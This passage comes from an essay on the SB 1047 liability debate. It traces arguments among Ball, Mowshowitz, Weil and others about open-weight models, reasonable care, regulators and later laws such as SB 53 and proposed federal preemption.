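The company in the example gave up those controls when it published the weights. According to Ramakrishnan, anyone with modest technical skill can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but he thinks they have not yet succeeded and may never succeed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) gave a similar warning and noted that China had embraced such models. An open-weight developer therefore has to do nearly all its prevention before release, mostly by testing the model and deciding whether to publish it.

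Ball argued that the bill's liability rules would make open models at the frontier "challenging, if not impossible". The list of factors a court would have considered gives him some support. The court would have compared a company's protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", with no allowance for whether those developers published their weights. The company in the example might have been compared with competitors that could monitor their users. Ball also objected to the yearly statement in which a developer had to assess how its protocol might fall short. He thought this would force an open-weight developer to admit that its models were less secure than closed ones, and that others would use the admission against the company, as a plaintiff's lawyer surely would have after a $500 million attack.

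Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might hold back some open models, but only to the extent that they were more dangerous. He pointed out that the bill already exempted copies outside the developer's control from its shutdown requirement. *My takes on SB 1047* set a more precise limit. A developer should withhold a model if it could do $500 million in damage or cause mass casualties without its safeguards, if someone could remove those safeguards for under $10 million by known methods, and if the benefits of release did not outweigh the harm. The last condition could have allowed the release of some fairly dangerous models. Open weights let outside researchers study how a model works, which Ramakrishnan counts as a benefit for safety, and they can reduce the power of a few large companies.

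A developer can also delay publication. Ramakrishnan describes staged release, in which operators of critical infrastructure get a new model early enough to find and fix their own weaknesses. In the example, the company could have given the grid operator access a few months before publishing the weights. This would not have made the weights safe forever, but it would have been a fairly easy precaution against this particular attack. Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz considered it in his August post.

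By 2026 leading companies were restricting access to their strongest models. OpenAI asked users to verify their identity for high-risk cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is the kind of performance loss Ball had in mind, although it affects only those topics.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. They described best practices for frontier models as still emerging in May 2024, so Ball's complaint that the bill relied on safety standards that "simply do not exist" was close to the truth when he made it. The complaint has become weaker since, and a company that published a highly capable model today with no staged access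 would find that decision harder to justify.

### Was careless release already unlawful?

Some opponents said the bill was pointless because negligence was already unlawful. Mowshowitz agreed that everyone already owed reasonable care. He argued that opponents who also called the bill a threat to open-source AI therefore faced a dilemma. Either their plans were already negligent, and the bill had merely exposed this, or their plans were lawful and would remain so.

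Existing law gave no clear answer on misuse by strangers, although the dilemma assumes that it did. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought many courts would probably hear a claim that a developer had failed to guard against foreseeable misuse. Courts have recently tended to excuse a defendant only if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies' own warnings would make that hard to argue. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even when misuse was foreseeable, because they thought liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. States might differ over AI in the same way. In 2026 Ramakrishnan still found it unclear how much liability developers should face for misuse under ordinary negligence principles, although he called it indefensible to say they should face none.

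A company planning an open release in 2024 could therefore have reasonably believed that it would probably never have to pay for what strangers did with its model. The bill would have made that belief less safe. According to Mowshowitz, it would have required developers to take derivatives into account, made carelessness easier to prove through public protocols and audits, and allowed the Attorney General to sue. Those are good reasons to support the bill, but they also explain why it could worry a company that was not knowingly planning to break the law.

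Ball had another reason to think the bill changed the law. He called broad liability waivers a key part of open-source software's success, and the bill the California Legislature passed would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted it to users. This would have mattered less in the example, because the grid operator had never agreed to the model's licence and a waiver in it would not have bound the operator.

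### Should the developer have paid even if it was careful?

Ball feared that the bill would impose "in essence, strict liability", especially for open models. He would have preferred what he understood to be Anthropic's proposal, under which a company's liability would depend largely on the quality of its safety plan. The final text made the plan only one of several considerations, which left companies less certain about whether they would be liable. Unlike strict liability, though, it still allowed a company to avoid liability by being careful.

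Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wanted the stricter rule, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), published by Lawfare in May 2024 and republished by the Institute for Law and AI, addressed the spring version of the bill. Weil argued that nobody yet knew how to make frontier models safe, so a company could follow every accepted practice and still cause a catastrophe. Proving that its precautions were inadequate would be very hard if no one had thought of better ones at the time. If developers had to pay anyway, he argued, they would have a reason to look for better precautions themselves.

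The August text's broader duty of care addressed part of this criticism, since a company could no longer assume that a fixed list of precautions was enough, but Weil's main point still applied. If the company in the example had tested its model thoroughly, and an unforeseeable discovery had later made the model far more dangerous, the victims would have borne the $500 million loss under the August text unless they could recover it from the attacker. Under Weil's rule, the company would have paid. He also thought fines should depend on the risk a model created rather than its training cost, which might have little to do with how much harm it could cause. For the largest risks, where full compensation would bankrupt the developer, he wanted compulsory insurance and punitive damages large enough to reflect harms that no insurer could cover.

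Weil acknowledged the concern that strict liability would inhibit innovation, but replied that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable after its developer has paid for the harm. Ramakrishnan disputes this because developers do not collect all the benefits of what they make. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft even though its model had only taught someone to code, and would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. The objection is particularly strong for open-weight models, whose developers give much of the benefit away. However, Weil's proposal was narrower than the rule Ramakrishnan attacks. At a minimum, he wanted strict liability for harms that arise from building systems with unpredictable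 capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour, and deliberate misuse only partly fits that description.

Courts probably would not have adopted Weil's rule on their own. He relied on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which imposes strict liability for uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI might conceivably qualify, but noted that courts rarely add to the list. Courts also usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control, and a developer that publishes its weights has given up control of them. The legislature would probably have had to write Weil's rule into the bill to make the company in the example pay without proof of carelessness.

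## Who should decide whether a developer had been careful enough?

A phrase like "reasonable care" leaves much of the decision to the people who apply it. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have chosen which companies to sue, and judges and juries would then have decided the cases. A new state body would also have had some influence, though its powers changed between versions of the bill. Ball doubted that any of them would stick to the bill's purpose, while Mowshowitz expected courts to apply common sense.

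### Reading the bill as written or as enforced

In February 2024 Mowshowitz accused critics like Ball of a "maximalist anti-realist reading" that assumed officials would enforce every clause to the letter. He argued that American law doesn't work that way, and that if it did, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that he saw no other workable way to analyse a bill, especially on a subject with little case law. He added that officials do enforce many laws as written, and gave building nuclear plants in America as an example. Courts can soften a law, but only through lawsuits that may bankrupt a young company.

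Ball also thought selective enforcement was a problem in itself. If officials have discretion, he wrote, the issue becomes "whose discretion is decisive". He expected political pressure to affect officials' choices as AI became more contentious, and he warned against defending a loosely written law just because the regulators would probably share one's priorities.

Ball had the better method, because a company deciding whether to train a model has to plan for what the state could do to it. But he didn't apply the method consistently. He left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his critique because he suspected a court would narrow it, and Mowshowitz was counting on the same kind of good sense. By August, Mowshowitz was relying more on the bill's exact wording, stressing that no agency could lower the $100 million threshold.

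One reader of Mowshowitz's guide on LessWrong imagined Governor Newsom seeing a misleading image on X and telling the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. In this scenario, the Attorney General objects that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, and Newsom asks what could be more catastrophic. Another reader, defending the bill, answered that it defined critical harm specifically, and offered to bet that the California Supreme Court would follow the definition. The critic pointed to the definition's clause on "other grave harms to public safety and security". But that clause covered only harms comparable to the other harms in the definition, such as mass casualties, so a misleading image would have fallen far outside it.

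The critic then proposed a different bet, that if the bill became law and survived intact, the new Board of Frontier Models would issue "best practices" on misinformation, deceptive imagery or other topics with no clear link to weapons or hacking. The other side replied that this was a much weaker claim, because non-binding guidance is not the same as a judge holding a company liable. The critic noted that the other side wasn't taking the bet, and the veto meant that nobody could have settled it. The weaker claim was also more plausible, since a board can publish advice on misinformation without persuading any court that misinformation is a critical harm.

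### How a regulator might drift

In June 2024, Ball had already explained in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* why he expected a regulator to expand its role. He assumed that within 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the incomes of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would put pressure on regulators. He used SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division as his example but meant the argument to apply to any agency that regulates AI models.

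He asked readers to imagine working there. If terrorists were using AI to attack water plants, the FBI would take over, and the division would have less to do than its founders expected. If no such attacks happened, its staff would spend their days filing safety certificates that they had no power to approve or reject. But people at a new agency want to prove its worth, so they would look for something else to police.

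Suppose parents then start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut fees. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff, and the teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful groups in California politics, demand action. Legislators ask whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and whether a child could use one to learn how to make a bomb. The division has no authority over any of this, but it oversees the models the schools use and depends on the legislators for its budget. So it rereads the developers' certificates and decides that their assurances about catastrophic risk may not be reasonable. It sends a stern letter, then a subpoena, and perhaps files a lawsuit, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

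The story is plausible, but Ball gave no example of a safety agency that had behaved this way. The pretext is the most convincing part, because the June text let the Attorney General seek fines without showing any harm. A dispute about paperwork could therefore have put real pressure on a company. The division could also have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which then had no minimum cost. Ball feared that it might use this power to bring nearly every model used in education or legal services under its control.

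A reader who shared these concerns replied that having no agency might be worse, because after a scandal politicians would write a new law in a panic, and it would probably be broader and subject to the same bad incentives. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in August, when he predicted that a law passed after an AI catastrophe would be much harsher than SB 1047. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow law now, though that law might not stay narrow.

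### Whether guidance would have become a rule

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and sent most of its paperwork to the Attorney General. Mowshowitz concluded that critics who feared an overactive regulator had got what they wanted. The remaining board would mainly set audit requirements and issue guidance. Developers wouldn't have to follow the guidance, but he thought it was better than none.

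Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that the division still existed "in all but name", and that the board's guidelines would probably become de facto rules. Mowshowitz's own account of the bill partly supports this. The bill required developers to consider industry best practices and other standards, and he took this to mean that those standards would help determine what was reasonable. A company that had ignored the state's advice before a disaster would have had to explain why to a jury, so most corporate lawyers would probably have told it to follow the advice.

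Still, the new limits on fines and the fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models removed several steps from Ball's story. The Attorney General's office has plenty of other work, so it would have had less need than a small new agency to invent a role for itself. But it would have faced political pressure, and it could have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

Mowshowitz accepted that reasonable care means "whatever judges and juries decide it means", after they have heard the arguments and expert testimony. He saw the alternatives as strict liability, a government checklist or a panel of government experts. He argued that if companies wanted the state to tell them in advance that they had met the standard, they would have to accept a government evaluation before release. Ball spent much of the following year looking for another option.

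### Ball's second look at liability

In early 2025 Ball wrote a two-part series on liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he admitted that during the SB 1047 debate he had been confused about liability too, including about what reasonable care was. He had since traced the history of American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In the mid-twentieth century, judges and scholars expanded manufacturers' liability to give companies a reason to make safer products. Ball blamed this expansion for a surge in lawsuits and an insurance crisis that drove some vaccine makers out of business and nearly closed many day-care centres.

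Ball's main example of what juries can do was Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. Although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered Roundup unlikely to cause cancer, a San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which courts cut to $21 million on appeal. The example is less clear-cut than Ball suggested, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. It still shows how hard it is for a company to predict a jury's verdict when experts disagree, as they do about AI.

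Ball's history was mostly a case against strict liability. He suggested that the "much more lenient" reasonable care standard might be better, and noted that SB 1047 had used it. A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he described SB 1047 as a tort liability bill "though not strict liability", although in August he had feared that it would amount to strict liability in practice. He also corrected a mistake in the first part, noting that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has recommended weighing risks against benefits when a product's design is at fault, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

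In the second part, Ball also accepted that tort law probably already applied to AI. Software companies have mostly avoided tort suits because their products rarely cause physical harm directly, their contracts disclaim liability, and lawyers have struggled to say what careful programming requires. But no general law shields them, and Ball thought they were becoming less protected in practice. An appeals court had let a case proceed against Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Ball considered doing nothing the riskiest course for AI companies because judges could expand liability without any new law.

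He offered two compromises. Companies could accept a central regulator, perhaps like the Food and Drug Administration, in return for protection from lawsuits. Or companies or a standards body could define best practices, and any company that met them would have a safe harbour. A company could still ignore the practices, but it would have to defend itself in court if sued.

Ball's more experimental idea was to let contracts divide the risk. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate the terms, and the developer might accept much more of the risk when dealing with a florist than with a hospital. In return, the law would shield the developer from tort claims. Ball acknowledged that this would not on its own cover catastrophes, which were the subject of SB 1047. He also doubted that liability gave companies much reason to prevent catastrophes, since managers tend to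 avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

### Victims who signed no contract

A reader whom another commenter called Cullen objected in Hyperdimensional that Ball had missed the central question of what a careless developer owes to a bystander. A person injured by someone else's use of AI never agreed to a contract. Either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss, and Cullen thought the developer should, because it was more to blame and could have prevented the harm more easily.

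Ball answered that he wasn't sure they disagreed. He thought safety advocates were preoccupied with harm to third parties and ignored the everyday risks that businesses and insurers worry about. He said contracts could help with some third-party harms but not with catastrophes, for which he had outlined a proposal "not that different from sb 1047". He still wanted the law to restrict liability tightly, because he expected lawyers to stretch the meaning of "critical harm" to cover ordinary events. He also objected to leaving highly technical decisions to "random judges and juries".

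Cullen replied that Ball's safe harbour was hardly a compromise, because it would give companies more protection than they already had. Under existing law, a company can cite its compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, but a jury may still find the standards inadequate. Cullen saw no reason to let companies with a financial interest set a standard that no jury could question, but thought a version with public oversight would be much better. Another commenter found the question complicated when a criminal misuses a model and cannot pay for the damage, but thought the developer should not be "totally off the hook".

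Cullen and the other commenter were right that contracts would do little for victims like the grid operator in the earlier example. Ball's doubts about juries are a reason to change who sets the standard, but not a reason to make the victim bear the loss.

### Private certifiers

Ball's next proposal included the public oversight that Cullen wanted. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggested creating a government commission to license private organisations, which would set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these organisations and submit to yearly audits. If it met the standards, nobody could sue it in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

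Several organisations would compete to certify developers, which creates a risk that developers would choose the most lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposed that if a certifier negligently overlooked one developer's failings, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. He would also have denied the commission any broad power to make rules, to prevent the kind of drift he had described in 2024.

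In the paper, he repeated his doubts about juries. He also argued that because intelligence underlies everything people do, it is hard to say which uses of human-level AI its developer could not reasonably have foreseen. He imagined a world of apelike humans in which someone finds and starts selling spring water that gives its drinkers full human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, he wrote, nobody would stay in the business for long. He also noted that phone companies don't pay for frauds committed over their lines.

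The spring example is a good argument against making developers pay for every foreseeable misuse, but SB 1047 was much narrower than that. The phone company is a closer comparison, though Ball himself noted that many industries like it are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Ball's scheme would have made companies' liability much clearer, but if a certified developer had been careless, though not grossly so, anyone harmed by a criminal's misuse of its model would have had no tort claim against it. Ball suggested that legislators could limit the full protection to incidents causing less than, for example, $500 million in damage. Above that, the law could presume that the developer had been careful and let victims try to prove otherwise, or it could remove the protection. If it removed the protection, victims of the largest disasters would have been about as free to sue as under SB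 1047.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Three months later Ball wrote a proposal with Ketan Ramakrishnan, whom Mowshowitz had cited in defence of SB 1047. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argued that the law should apply to large AI developers and not to particular models. The law might cover a company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, and left open what rules those firms should follow.

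They mostly set aside the merits of SB 1047 and focused on its use of training compute to decide which models to cover. Mowshowitz had called compute the best available proxy for dangerous capabilities. But in September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it used more computing power on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

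Applying the law to companies rather than individual models would fix much of this problem. It would also let regulators examine activities that no test of a single model can reveal, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff. But it wouldn't settle how careful a company must be or who should decide that.

### What Ball has said about the evidence

In August 2024 Ball promised to update his views if evidence emerged that AI was becoming as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared. His statements about the danger have since become stronger. In his April 2025 paper he expected that AI would soon match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks and make malicious actors more capable. In July he and Ramakrishnan wrote that some released models "may well have somewhat dangerous capabilities", though they considered the most worrying properties uncertain and contested.

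That year Ball also spent five months at the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the federal AI Action Plan. Afterwards he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the risks of misuse "do exist and are real". He mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable for a pandemic is enough, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He also said AI companies were responsible for mitigating some well-known dangers. This position differs considerably from his comparison of AI developers with laptop makers.

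However, he hasn't endorsed SB 1047. He told the podcast he was mainly concerned that early regulation could lock society into a bad arrangement. In April 2025 he still thought the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, though he said this could change. He also expected any liability regime to amount to strict liability for the developers of these models. He made these statements before Anthropic began, in 2026, to treat its models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons.

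### What the later laws kept

Soon after the veto, Ball discussed the parts of SB 1047 he thought worth saving on the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He liked the idea of companies publishing their safety plans, partly because comparing them would help clarify what reasonable care meant. He also saw promise in audits and whistleblower protections. Mowshowitz had called SB 1047 a transparency bill "at heart" and thought the country most lacked visibility into the companies' work.

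SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept much of what they agreed on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law requires safety frameworks that address catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes, and legislators removed a plan for independent audits shortly before passing it.

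Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the bill would apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue and had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These criteria moved towards the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favoured, but kept the compute threshold they criticised. Ball told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September. He doubted it would ease the public's main worries about AI, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

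Under SB 53 a company largely sets its own standard and must then follow it. The Attorney General depends heavily on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn of violations. Transformer pointed out that judges and juries could also use the companies' published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in an ordinary negligence case. Juries may therefore still decide whether a developer was careful enough, which Ball wanted to avoid, though they would have better evidence than in 2024.

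New York has since enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has followed, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress may override the states. In 2024, Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed that federal law should stop states from regulating AI models. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) called Ball a key figure in the push for a moratorium on AI regulation. Mowshowitz also preferred a federal law in principle, but in 2024 he had lost hope that Congress would pass a comparable one soon. He wrote that he would be glad to see such a law replace SB 1047.

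In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that time, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", and large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

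In September, Senate negotiators wanted a draft bill to go further by overriding state AI laws, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Ball had long wanted the federal government to take over from the states, but a federal power to block releases is close to the centralised control he had warned about. In 2025 he had suggested accepting a central regulator only in exchange for strong protection from lawsuits.
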